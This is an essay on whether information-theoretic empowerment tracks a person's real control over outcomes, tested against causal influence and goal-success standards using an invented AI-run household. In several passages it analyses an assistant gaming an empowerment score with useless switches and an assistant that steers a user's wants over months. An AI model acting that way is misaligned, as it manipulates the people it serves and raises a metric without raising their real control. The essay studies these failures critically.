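# What could serve as ground truth for a person's real control over outcomes

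## What empowerment measures and why it needs an independent check

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the actions of an agent (an animal, a robot or a person) can affect what happens next. The calculation uses only what the agent can do and what follows from it, not what the agent wants. Artificial life researchers devised the measure to study how organisms and simple robots might choose between situations when they have no particular task. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed that AI assistants should act to raise people's empowerment and thereby give them more control over their lives.

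The proposal assumes that a person with more bits has more control. Validating the measure means comparing the bits with a standard, a second quantity obtained in some other way. The four main candidates for this standard are the causal influence of a person's choices on outcomes, her success rate across many possible goals, the size of the set of outcomes she can bring about, and whether she endorses an arrangement after thinking it over.

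### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, where they looked for a single quantity that would rank situations for any organism, whatever its body or task. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives a person more things to do, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves open. In each case, the better position offers more options. But counting options is too crude. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, points out that several actions can lead to the same result, and that one action can lead to different results on different occasions.

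Their solution treats the world as a communication line. The agent's action is the message that goes in, and the later state of the world is the message that comes out. Imagine an observer who sees only the later state and tries to work out which action the agent took. The mutual information between action A and later state S is the amount by which the observer's uncertainty about the action falls, on average:

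I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

Here H(A), the entropy of the action, is the observer's uncertainty about the action before seeing the later state. For N equally likely actions it is log₂ N bits, so two actions give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the later state. If that state always reveals the action, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals H(A). If the state is the same whatever the agent does, the observer learns nothing and the mutual information is zero.

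This quantity still depends on the agent's habits, because an agent that always does the same thing leaves nothing to find out. To remove the dependence, one takes the largest value that any way of choosing actions could produce:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

That maximum is the channel capacity, the most information an input can carry to an output. It depends only on the probability of each later state given each action, which the agent's body and surroundings determine. In practice, A is usually a sequence of n actions and S is the state n steps later, where n is the horizon. Standard algorithms find the maximum when there are finitely many actions and states.

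An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has zero bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states has 1 bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states yields log₂ N bits. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a walker on an open grid that can step in four directions or stand still. The result was the logarithm of the number of cells the walker can reach, which is 5 after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Five steps therefore give 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the walker can push. Near the box, the five-step figure rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same final cell with the box in a different place counts as a different state. When they left the box out of the walker's sensor reading, the increase disappeared,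 although the walker could push the box exactly as before.

An empowerment figure in bits therefore depends on a list of actions, a horizon and a description of the later state, all of which somebody has to choose. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of description explicit by including a "sensor" in the formula. This sensor is a matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

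### Why some researchers want assistants to maximize it

An assistant that tries to give people what they want must first find out what that is. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite arguments that people's goals change, that observers cannot always identify them, and that predictions of them remain uncertain. An assistant can raise someone's empowerment without knowing their goals. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of two people in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. She is more empowered because she can reach more places, whether or not she wants to leave.

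*AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", turned the idea into a training method for assistive agents. In one example, a helper can open doors for a person, but one door is too small for her and two others lead to the same place. Opening a door adds to her empowerment only if it adds a distinguishable destination. The method did not beat an assistant that already knew the person's goal, and the paper recommends it for cases where the goal is hard to infer.

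*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models that suggest code. The assistant learns to complete text only as far as another model can readily predict it, then stop so that the programmer makes the next real decision. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The result is encouraging, but preference for an assistant is not yet evidence about control, and the training rule uses the predictability of text as a proxy for empowerment.

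Researchers also use empowerment to detect harm or capacity. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower one simulated user in small grid worlds and found that a bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use it to sort artificial agents into zero, intermediate and high agency. If empowerment, which is measured in bits, does not match a person's real control over outcomes, an assistant trained to increase it will pursue the wrong goal, and auditors who rely on it will miss losses that matter or report losses that don't.

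### The claim that empowerment resists gaming

Most measures become less reliable once someone optimizes them, a regularity known as Goodhart's law. For example, a school judged by test scores teaches to the test. Some advocates of empowerment, writing in online discussions of AI alignment, claim that it is about as immune to this problem as any objective can be. They argue from instrumental convergence, the observation that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources, safety and room to manoeuvre. If plans for almost any goal begin by gaining power to act, they reason, then an assistant that does not know a person's goal can hardly go wrong by increasing that person's power. They therefore expect empowerment to stray less than any other objective from whatever the person turns out to want. They acknowledge that practical approximations of empowerment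 may be open to gaming even if the exact quantity is not.

Critics answer that people often want to give up options. A tourist boards a submarine, a protester has herself tied to a tree, a pilot wants to land, and each ends up with fewer possible futures. An assistant that maximized long-run options would save a person's money and never let her spend it. Advocates partly agree. They say empowerment is a proxy for what people value over the long term, and an assistant would have to learn their short-term wishes in some other way. Critics also worry that an assistant might raise a person's empowerment score by changing the person, for instance by making her want power more.

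The dispute cannot be settled in these terms. Gaming a measure means raising the score without raising what the score stands for, so showing that a measure is hard to game requires both quantities, and the convergence argument provides only one. The strongest version of the argument makes empowerment the best proxy by definition, so it gives no information about any actual assistant.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a small example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can let the goals respond to her actions, or it can block them and give her seven switches that affect nothing else. The switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the working goals about 3.7, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the switches.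 That choice is a complete failure if control means the ability to reach one's goals, but if control means influence over anything at all, the assistant isn't gaming the measure, because she does command more states.

The example also exposes a gap in the convergence argument. A person with any of the four goals would ignore the switchboard. She and others like her would converge on power they can use, but channel capacity also includes a great deal that is useless to them.

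### Potential, exercised, actual and felt control

Even an accurate measure can fail a check if the standard measures a different kind of control. Empowerment measures potential control, which is what a person could bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) ignore the agent's behaviour when they compute it in *Keep Your Options Open*, and compare this to removing a robot's controller and studying the empty shell. Exercised control is what the person did bring about. Someone who could move house but stays put has potential control over where they live but has not exercised it.

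Several recent papers blur the distinction because finding the maximum takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues drop the maximum and use the mutual information under the agents' actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment. This measures variation in behaviour rather than exercised control. If a woman wants music every evening, and always presses the music button and gets her music, she has exercised control, but her effective empowerment is zero because an observer could have predicted the press. Anyone who validates a tool that reports "empowerment" has to find out whether it computes the maximum or effective empowerment.

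The other distinction is between actual control and felt control, which is how much control a person believes she has. The original definition can blur the two because it uses the agent's own sensor reading as the later state, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, she will never know that she has this control, and on their definition it adds nothing to her empowerment. But perceiving an effect is different from believing that one caused it. The review *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and surroundings, from the approximation it obtains when it relies on a poor model of the world.

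When a person uses an assistant, her empowerment can be calculated from her own beliefs or from the assistant's model of her situation. The first calculation will drift towards measuring how much control she feels she has, and the second will include any errors in the assistant's model. A standard has to capture her actual control, and neither model guarantees that.

### Five arrangements

An invented household illustrates these differences. Ana lives with an AI assistant that runs the house. Once a day she must press one of four buttons, labeled visit, walk, music and sleep. The table lists five ways the assistant might have set things up and Ana's empowerment over a single choice in each case.

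| Arrangement | What happens | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Each button brings the outcome on its label 90% of the time; otherwise nothing happens. | 1.8 bits |
| Swapped | As in Direct, except that every button brings a different outcome from the one on its label. Ana does not know this. | 1.8 bits |
| Guesser | The buttons are dead. The assistant infers Ana's wish from her diary and fulfils it 95% of the time; otherwise nothing happens. | 0 bits |
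| Lights | The four outcomes are out of reach. Ana can flip one of seven lights, or none. | 3 bits |
| Shaped | As in Direct, after months in which the assistant steered what Ana wants. | 1.8 bits |

In Direct, an observer who sees a visit, a walk, music or sleep knows which button Ana pressed. One time in ten, nothing happens and the observer learns nothing about which one she pressed. The mutual information is therefore H(A) − 0.1 × H(A), or 0.9 × H(A). H(A) is at most 2 bits, when Ana presses the four buttons equally often, so her empowerment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. If she actually chose music on half the days, a walk on a quarter, a visit on an eighth and sleep on an eighth, H(A) would be 1.75 bits and her effective empowerment would be about 1.58 bits, while her empowerment would stay at 1.8.

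Swapped has the same value because each outcome still has its own button. An observer who knows the wiring can tell from the outcome which button Ana pressed just as well as before. The calculation doesn't use the labels or Ana's expectations, so the value is unaffected by the fact that she never gets what she asks for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a two-goal version of this case to prove that such a relabelling reduces the chance of success to zero without changing information measures.

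In Guesser, the outcome is the same whichever button Ana presses, so the capacity from buttons to outcomes is zero. But a log of her days would show presses and outcomes agreeing almost perfectly, because she presses the button for what she wants and the assistant delivers what she wants. If she wanted the four things equally often, the mutual information in the log would be 0.95 × 2, or 1.9 bits, higher than in Direct. Because this agreement comes from her wish and not from the button, the definition has to treat the action as set freely, independently of everything else in the house. The agreement is also why Ana could feel more in control in Guesser than anywhere else.

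The zero also depends on the list of actions. If that list included writing in the diary, and Ana had learned to write in it with the assistant in mind, she could have up to 1.9 bits of empowerment through the diary alone.

Lights is the simplest case to calculate. Ana has eight choices with eight distinguishable results, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This is a one-step version of the switchboard example. With a thousand lights instead of seven, her empowerment would be just under 10 bits, but she would still have no visit, walk, music or sleep.

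Shaped repeats the arithmetic of Direct. Ana's wants do not appear in the formula, so neither does their history.

If the description of the later state includes only the four outcomes and not the lights, empowerment falls to zero in Lights and stays at 1.8 in Direct. This fixes the Lights result within the framework, but it relies on a judgement from outside the measure about what matters to Ana. No such change fixes Swapped or Shaped, because both have the same empowerment as Direct whatever we record about the outcome of a press.

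### What a usable standard needs

Checking a measure of empowerment requires a standard obtained independently of it. On the open grid, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so comparing it with a count of those cells would only test the arithmetic. Klyubin and colleagues came closer to a real check when they compared the ten-step empowerment of each cell in a maze with its average distance from every other cell. They found that cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer to the rest, but added that this relationship would no longer hold if a predator entered the maze. However, they calculated both numbers from the same map, so an error in the map would have affected both. Similarly, if the assistant in Ana's house wrongly believes that the buttons do what their labels say, its estimate of her empowerment will agree with its forecast of her success even though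 the forecast is wrong.

The standard must also be observable. Potential control concerns things a person mostly does not do, so the standard has to end in something recordable, such as what follows a randomly chosen press, whether Ana got the walk she set out to get, or her answer in an interview. Felt control is the easiest to collect, but it would mislead in Guesser.

Finally, the standard has to matter to the person. Klyubin and colleagues imagined a creature in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Keeping the flash gives the creature higher empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful in any ordinary sense. Valuing the flash for this reason makes sense in a theory of how senses evolve, but it is a poor basis for deciding how someone should live. Heitzig and Potham similarly object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability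 to attain goals, and they replace it with a measure of goal attainment.

This last requirement is the hardest to combine with independence and observation. We can test Ana's buttons without asking her anything, but we have to ask her which outcomes matter, and in Shaped the assistant has been influencing her answer for months.

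## Causal influence on outcomes as the standard

On this view, a person controls an outcome to the extent that it would have gone differently had she acted differently. A driver controls a car, for example, because it would have gone elsewhere if she had turned the wheel differently. Many people find this the most natural definition of control. It is also practical for checking empowerment, because causal influence does not depend on what the person believes, so it cannot be confused with felt control, and an experimenter can measure it without asking her what she wants.

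### Defining influence by intervention

An outcome can regularly follow an action without depending on it. In Guesser, music plays on 95% of the days when Ana presses the music button, but only because the assistant has read her diary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates the two cases. In this notation, do(A = a) means someone sets the action to a from outside, regardless of what the person wanted or usually does, and lets everything else respond. If Ana wants her four outcomes equally often in Guesser, P(music | music button) is 0.95, while P(music | do(music button)) is about 0.24, the same as for any other button.

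Influence compares the outcomes under two actions set in this way:

Influence = max over a, a′ of ½ Σₛ |P(s | do(a)) − P(s | do(a′))|

The term after the maximum is the total-variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two actions. It is 0 if both actions give every outcome the same probability and 1 if they never lead to the same outcome. The maximum selects the two actions whose results differ most, so the figure describes potential control.

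In Direct, the visit button brings a visit and the music button brings music, each with probability 0.9, and otherwise they do nothing. The distance is therefore ½ × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) = 0.9. Swapped and Shaped also give 0.9, because in both, every button still has its own outcome. Guesser gives 0. Lights gives 1 if the outcome includes the lights and 0 if it includes only the visit, the walk, the music and the sleep.

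### The replaced-input test

Measuring influence requires an intervention. A switch could be placed between Ana's buttons and the rest of the house. On a random fifth of days, the switch discards her press and sends the signal of a randomly chosen button instead. The experimenter groups these days by the signal sent and compares what followed. In Direct, the walk signal brings a walk nine times in ten, whatever Ana pressed. In Guesser, all four groups show the same mixture of outcomes. The assistant must not know which signals are replacements, or it could treat them differently.

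Comparing replaced days with normal ones without the sorting can miss Ana's control. If she wants the four outcomes equally often, the comparison finds no difference even in Direct, because her own presses and the random ones both produce each outcome on 22.5% of days. Replacing her presses with a fixed default avoids this problem, but it measures exercised control, meaning how far her actual choices move outcomes away from the default. If the switch always sends the sleep signal, normal and replaced days in Direct are 0.675 apart, and this distance would fall to zero if Ana always chose sleep herself.

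Chance also inflates the result. With 40 replaced days per button in Guesser, two groups drawn from the same mixture would typically differ by about 0.17, and taking the largest of the six distances between buttons raises the estimate further. One remedy is to use half of the data to choose the pair of buttons and the event with the largest difference, and the other half to measure that difference. On average, this measurement will not overstate the influence.

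Even a perfect test yields only averages, because the house receives one signal a day and nobody sees what another signal would have done that day. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit when it compares the effects of different histories of AI use on people. No one lives through both histories, so a comparison of groups estimates an average difference.

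An average over many days can miss an influence that is present on each of them. Suppose two perfectly reliable buttons, one for music and one for a walk, trade functions at random each morning without any sign. Every day, pressing the other button would have changed the outcome. Yet each button brings music half the time and a walk half the time, so the distance between them is zero. Zero is arguably the right answer for potential control, since Ana cannot use a dependence she cannot predict. If a panel showed her the day's wiring, the experimenter could sort the days by wiring and would find a distance of 1.

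The total-variation distance between two actions is the smallest possible share of days on which they would lead to different results. In Direct, the visit and music buttons would therefore have led to different results on at least 90% of days.

### Choosing what "without the AI" means

The test above leaves the assistant in place and changes only what Ana does. To measure how much control the assistant has given her or taken away, an auditor also needs to compare the result with a world without it, and there are several possible ones. If someone switches the assistant off tonight, the buttons in Direct may stop working, which would reduce her influence from 0.9 to zero. If an ordinary wired control panel replaces it, her influence may stay at 0.9. If the assistant had never arrived, Ana might have kept up habits and friendships that gave her other ways to arrange a visit or a walk.

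Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat the choice of comparison as part of the quantity to estimate. The comparison can be "no AI" or a different way of delivering the same help. They also distinguish the loss of a useful tool from a change in the person who used it, since someone who does worse without the tool has not necessarily lost any skill. Switching off Ana's assistant for an evening would show how much the house depends on it, but not how living with it for months had changed her.

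When researchers can't run the comparison, they sometimes simulate it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measure how heavily programmers rely on AI tools. They record a programmer's keystrokes and screen, turn the recording into a list of steps, and have a language model replace each AI-assisted step with the steps an average user would have taken unaided. If the real session has n steps and the simulated one has m, the score is (m − n)/m, the fraction of steps saved. A session of 150 steps that would have taken 200 without the tool scores 0.25.

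Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, giving half of them one hour for a task and the other half four hours. They expected people in a hurry to rely more on tools. The average score was 0.451 in the short sessions and 0.308 in the long ones (p = 0.018). The fraction of code that came from the tool was also higher in the short sessions, but not significantly (p = 0.072). This is modest evidence that the score tracks reliance, and it comes from a single manipulation. Human raters also found more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps plausible. But a plausible step may not be the one the programmer would have taken, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the simulation carries over into the score. The simulation produces the same alternative for someone who could not have written the feature at all as for someone who could have written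 it in ten minutes.

A simulation of what would have happened without the assistant is a weak basis for a standard meant to correct models. If a language model produces both that simulation and the estimate of a person's empowerment, the two can agree because they contain the same mistake.

### Experiments that used contingency as the truth

For sixty years, psychologists have used a simple form of causal influence as ground truth to test how accurately people judge their own control. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, gave people two buttons and two possible outcomes. They defined the true degree of control as the contingency, the difference between an outcome's probability after one button and its probability after the other. With two outcomes, this difference equals the total-variation distance.

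Their apparatus read the outcomes from a punched paper tape, with one channel for each button. Because they had punched the tape in advance, a participant's choices and the outcomes could not share a hidden cause as they do in Guesser. For every trial, the tape also held the outcome of the button the participant did not press, an individual counterfactual that a field test can never observe.

The first experiment produced usable data from 46 employees of a telephone company, who worked in pairs. One person pressed the buttons while the other watched a copy of the display. Each problem lasted 60 trials, after which both people rated the presser's control from 0 to 100. Some pairs tried to make a "score" light appear as often as possible. Others had to learn to produce either of two neutral symbols at will, and named the one they wanted before each press. Jenkins and Ward told everyone that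 control meant being able to produce both outcomes. The table gives the pressers' median ratings.

| Chance of the first outcome after each button | True contingency | Rating when seeking the score light | Rating when naming a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 13% and 13% | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 80% and 50% | 0.3 | 55 | 40 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 55 | 65 |

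In Jenkins and Ward's experiment, participants who were trying to turn on the score light gave their highest rating of control to a problem in which the buttons did nothing and the light came on 80% of the time. Across participants and problems, ratings correlated at 0.70 with the number of successful trials. When Jenkins and Ward held the number of successes constant, the correlation between ratings and the contingency participants had actually experienced between button presses and outcomes averaged 0.13 and was never significant. Participants who only watched made the same errors as those who pressed the buttons, so the excitement of playing cannot explain the result.

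Jenkins and Ward ran a second experiment to test whether the participants had simply understood "control" as getting what they wanted. They asked 32 students more concrete questions. Some estimated how often their best outcome would appear if a coin chose the buttons, in effect imagining the replaced-input test. Others estimated how often they could produce each outcome if they switched their aim. The answers were unrelated to the true contingencies. Only 18 of the 32 gave higher values to the problems with real control than to those without, against 16 expected by chance. The participants did not know how much difference their choices made, even when the questions did not depend on the meaning of "control".

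In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested whether errors in judging control depend on mood. Student volunteers chose whether to press a button, and then a light either came on or did not. Their true degree of control was P(light | press) minus P(light | no press). *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* recounts that students who were not depressed overestimated their control over a light they could not affect, while mildly depressed students judged their control more accurately. Psychologists call the overestimate the illusion of control and the difference between the groups depressive realism.

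The finding that depressed people judge their control more accurately has not held up well. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a preregistered version of one of Alloy's experiments with 246 online workers and 134 students. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, participants completed 40 rounds. Some had no control and saw the light on a quarter of rounds, some had no control and saw it on three quarters, and some had partial control. Dev and colleagues found no sign that depressive symptoms made judgements more accurate, and in the online sample people with more symptoms overestimated their control. Alloy objected, in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, that the new study had repeated only one of her four experiments, had asked for estimates throughout instead of at the end, and had found no illusion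 of control in the nondepressed participants. The last objection has some force, because a study that doesn't produce the illusion in nondepressed people can hardly test whether depressed people are less prone to it.

*Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that a meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco (2012) found a depressive realism effect of only d = −0.07 (in standard deviations). Depressed and nondepressed people both overestimated their control, by 0.53 and 0.60 respectively. The overestimate is the important result for choosing a standard, because if an assistant makes good outcomes more frequent, people may report more control even when their own choices make no difference.

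The experiments also reveal a weakness in contingency as a standard, which is that not pressing is harder to define than pressing. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that Msetfi and colleagues found the original depressive realism effect only when the pauses between trials were long and the light came on often. During a pause, the participant cannot act and the light never comes on. Suppose the light follows 75% of presses and also 75% of the 20 trials on which someone doesn't press, so the contingency is zero. If we also count 40 pauses as cases of not pressing, the light follows only 15 of 60 such cases, or 25%, and the contingency becomes 0.5. By that count, a participant who claims some control is correct. The same problem arises in an assistant's log whenever the user is asleep, in another room or waiting for something to load.

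People's habits make unaided observation even less reliable. *Illusions of causality* suggests that depressed people may judge control differently partly because they are more passive and act less often. Someone who presses almost every time rarely finds out what happens when she doesn't. An auditor who has only her log has the same problem, so the replaced-input test needs its own random choices. People who judge control well seem to run small experiments. Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, found that judgements improved with age as participants became better at choosing actions that would reveal how much control they had.

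Romain Ligneul proposed a more general, causal definition of controllability in 2021. It uses transfer entropy, which in this setting is the number of bits by which knowing the action improves a forecast of the next state, once the forecaster already knows the current state:

Transfer entropy = I(A; S′ | S)

In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues tested whether people track something like this quantity. Participants explored an artificial environment and predicted what would happen next, 50 in a behavioural experiment and 32 in a brain scanner. The results fitted an account in which people compare an "actor" model, which predicts from the state and the action, with a "spectator" model, which predicts from the state alone. The more the actor model outperforms the spectator model, the more controllable the environment seems. A further experiment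 with 54 people used mild electric shocks. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2022), those who could not avoid the shocks later relied more on the spectator model, while those who received as many shocks but could act to avoid them made better use of the actor model. A person's sense of control can therefore depend on what happened to her before the task.

Transfer entropy measures causal influence only if nothing else drives both the actions and the outcomes. In Guesser, where the buttons don't work, the log of Ana's days would still give 1.9 bits. Adding the diary to the known state would bring this to zero, because her press adds no information once we know her wish. But if the diary also predicted her presses perfectly in Direct, the same correction would give zero there too, even though those buttons do work. Reanalyzing the logs couldn't then distinguish the two houses, so someone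 would have to press a button the diary doesn't predict.

### Backup causes

Suppose Ana presses the music button and music starts. If she had pressed any of the other three buttons, the assistant would have ignored it and started the same music a moment later. Her influence is zero because all four buttons lead to music, even though her press plainly started the music.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles such cases. In its simplest version, we can keep some parts of the situation as they actually were while we change the action. The assistant's backup did not start the music that evening. If we keep the backup idle and remove Ana's press, no music plays, so her press counts as a cause. The definition also requires that both the press and the music actually happened and that the proposed cause includes nothing unnecessary.

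The Halpern-Pearl definition correctly identifies what started the music, but it does not show that Ana controls whether there is music. She cannot have a quiet evening, because the assistant is ready to step in. Holding the assistant's inaction fixed would credit her with a power she lacks. The definition is therefore useful for tracing exercised control over a particular event, as when an investigator asks who caused an accident. For potential control, the influence figure of zero is correct.

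The figure doesn't distinguish a dead button from a working button with a backup. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to disable the backup on some days and repeat the test. The result also depends on which actions the test includes. Suppose Ana had asked the assistant to play music whenever she forgot, and could withdraw the request. A test of tonight's buttons alone would miss her influence, which the test would detect if it also counted the request among her actions.

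### Influence in the wrong direction, and influence from wishes

Swapped is a more serious problem. As with empowerment, the miswiring leaves Ana's influence unchanged at 0.9. Jenkins and Ward's index has the same limit because they took the absolute value of their difference. One could keep the sign by subtracting the chance of music after the other buttons from its chance after the music button, which gives 0.9 in Direct. In Swapped, one of the three other buttons brings music 90% of the time, so the result is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The signed version detects the miswiring only because it treats the labels as a record of what Ana is trying to do, so it partly measures success at a goal.

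A defender of influence can correctly reply that Ana would have full use of the buttons if she learned the wiring. That makes 0.9 a reasonable description of what a well-informed person could do in her place, but not of what Ana can do tonight.

In Guesser, Ana's measured influence depends on where we intervene. Setting her button from outside has no effect on the outcome, but if we changed her wish from music to a walk, she would get a walk 95% of the time. The table shows her influence on the four outcomes under each kind of intervention, assuming she presses the button labeled with what she wants whenever there is one.

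| Arrangement | Setting the button | Setting the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guesser | 0 | 0.95 |
| Lights | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | 0.9 |

One reason to intervene on wishes rather than acts is that a person with a severe disability may depend on a carer who understands her without a word, and it seems harsh to say that she has no control over her day. But if the carer stops paying attention or decides to overrule her, she has nothing to fall back on. Intervening on acts reveals this vulnerability, which intervening on wishes would miss as long as the carer behaves well.

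Wishes are also harder to set than actions. An experimenter can replace a button press without Ana's help, but can only ask her to adopt a goal, much as Jenkins and Ward asked participants to name a symbol. In Guesser, an assigned wish would have an effect only through the act of writing it in the diary.

A person's wishes also don't always begin with her. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots and traced who had introduced or influenced each requirement of the task. The chatbots accounted for 11% to 26% of this influence, with a larger share for specific details than for overall aims. When ten users saw such an analysis of their own conversations, their view of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The percentages come from a language model's reading of each conversation,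 with no test of whether users would have reached the same requirements alone, so they do not measure causal influence. But they suggest that an experimenter who starts from the user's wish may credit her with choices that partly came from the assistant. Shaped is an extreme case of this, and neither column of the table reflects it.

### Why agreement with empowerment proves little

Empowerment is a causal quantity because its formula treats the action as freely set. It uses the same probabilities as influence, P(s | do(a)). An experimenter who runs a replaced-input test can calculate either number from the resulting table of outcome frequencies for each signal.

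Influence and empowerment are both zero exactly when every action leads to the same mixture of outcomes. Influence also limits how high or low empowerment can be. With N available actions, empowerment is at most log₂ N times the influence. Direct reaches that limit, since 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. For the lower limit, suppose Ana chose equally often between the two buttons whose outcomes differ most. An observer could then guess her choice correctly 95% of the time, so empowerment must be at least 0.71 bits. The main difference is that influence compares only two actions at a time. A single working light switch and a thousand-light panel both have an influence of 1, while empowerment rises from 1 bit to almost 10.

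A study that found a strong correlation between empowerment and causal influence would therefore confirm the arithmetic linking the two and, if it intervened properly, the accuracy of the probabilities. That accuracy is worth checking because the replaced-input test would expose a tool that took Ana's log in Guesser at face value, or an assistant that incorrectly modeled its buttons as working.

The test cannot show that bits are the right thing to count. Swapped passes it, and so does Lights whenever the lights count as outcomes.

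## Success across randomly sampled goals as the standard

In Swapped, Ana's choices shape her day, but she never gets what she asks for. Many people would say she has no real control, because control is worth having only if it gets people what they want, whatever that is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a similar view, which philosophers call dispositional, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is a form of power because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because she can't achieve most goals.

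The plain version of this standard is an average:

Success = Σ over goals g of w(g) × P(g comes about | the person pursues g)

The sum runs over a goal family, which is a list of possible goals with weights w(g) that add up to 1. Averaging over the family reduces the effect of a lucky match between one goal and what the surroundings provide.

Suppose the family of goals consists of Ana's four outcomes, weighted equally, and she presses the button labeled with what she wants whenever there is one. Her success rate is 0.9 in Direct, 0 in Swapped, 0.95 in Guesser, 0 in Lights and 0.9 in Shaped. Swapped and Lights now get the scores we would intuitively expect. The lights don't affect the score because no goal in the family concerns them. However, Guesser gets the highest score even though its buttons do nothing.

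Ana's success rate in Swapped is zero given what she actually does, but it would be 0.9 if she knew the wiring. We can calculate a success rate from either the best possible behavior or the person's real behavior. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to show why this choice matters. Any reader could buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that readers have the power to win. A standard for real control should use what the person would really do, including their mistakes.

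### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham turn success rates into a measure in bits. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, namely those in which the person has what she wanted. Her capability for goal g in state s, written C(s), follows from three rules:

- C(s) = 1 if s already satisfies the goal.
- C(s) = 0 if s is a final state that does not satisfy it.
- Otherwise C(s) = γ × the average of C(s′) over the possible next states s′.

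The average assumes that the person pursues g, that other people behave as the model predicts and that the assistant follows its own policy. The calculation works backwards from the final states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later successes count for less. If a walk takes three steps to arrange and then happens nine times in ten, Ana's capability for it with γ = 0.99 is 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 0.87. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this rule from axioms and say they chose the simplest formula that fits.

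They then combine the capabilities for all goals into the person's individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ over goals g of C(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favors goals that the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula in four steps:

1. Power should treat all goals alike, rise with every capability and ignore goals that are out of reach. When two situations differ only in some goals, the other goals should not affect the comparison. These conditions force a sum in which each capability goes through the same function f.
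2. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. The function f must therefore curve upwards.
3. Discounting all capabilities equally should not change which of two situations gives more power. That makes f a power of C, and the upward curve puts ζ above 1.
4. The power from two unrelated situations should add up, which requires the logarithm.

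With this formula, a person who can bring about any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

The second step reflects a judgment about reliability, which Heitzig and Potham explained in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For example, one person might be able to choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes. With ζ = 1, their sums are equal, because 2 × 1 = 4 × ½. With any larger exponent, the sum is higher for the certain outcomes. At ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 1 bit and the coin tosses give 0.

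Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 based on three cases, each with k possible outcomes. A person who can choose any outcome has log₂ k bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If each outcome occurs with probability 1/k whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ k. They interpret this last case as nature having all the power, and argue that it should lie as far below zero as full control lies above it, which requires ζ = 2.

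This argument appeals to symmetry and gives no evidence about how people value reliability. It also relies on a negative score, which Heitzig and Potham rule out elsewhere in the paper by requiring every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. A more practical reason to use 2 is that C² is easy to interpret. Apart from discounting, it is the chance that two independent attempts at the goal would both succeed.

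If we ignore discounting and use only Ana's four goals, ζ = 2 gives log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.70 bits, in Direct and Shaped, and about 1.85 bits in Guesser. In Swapped and Lights the sum is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. The requirement that the present state satisfy some goal prevents this by adding a goal Ana has already attained.

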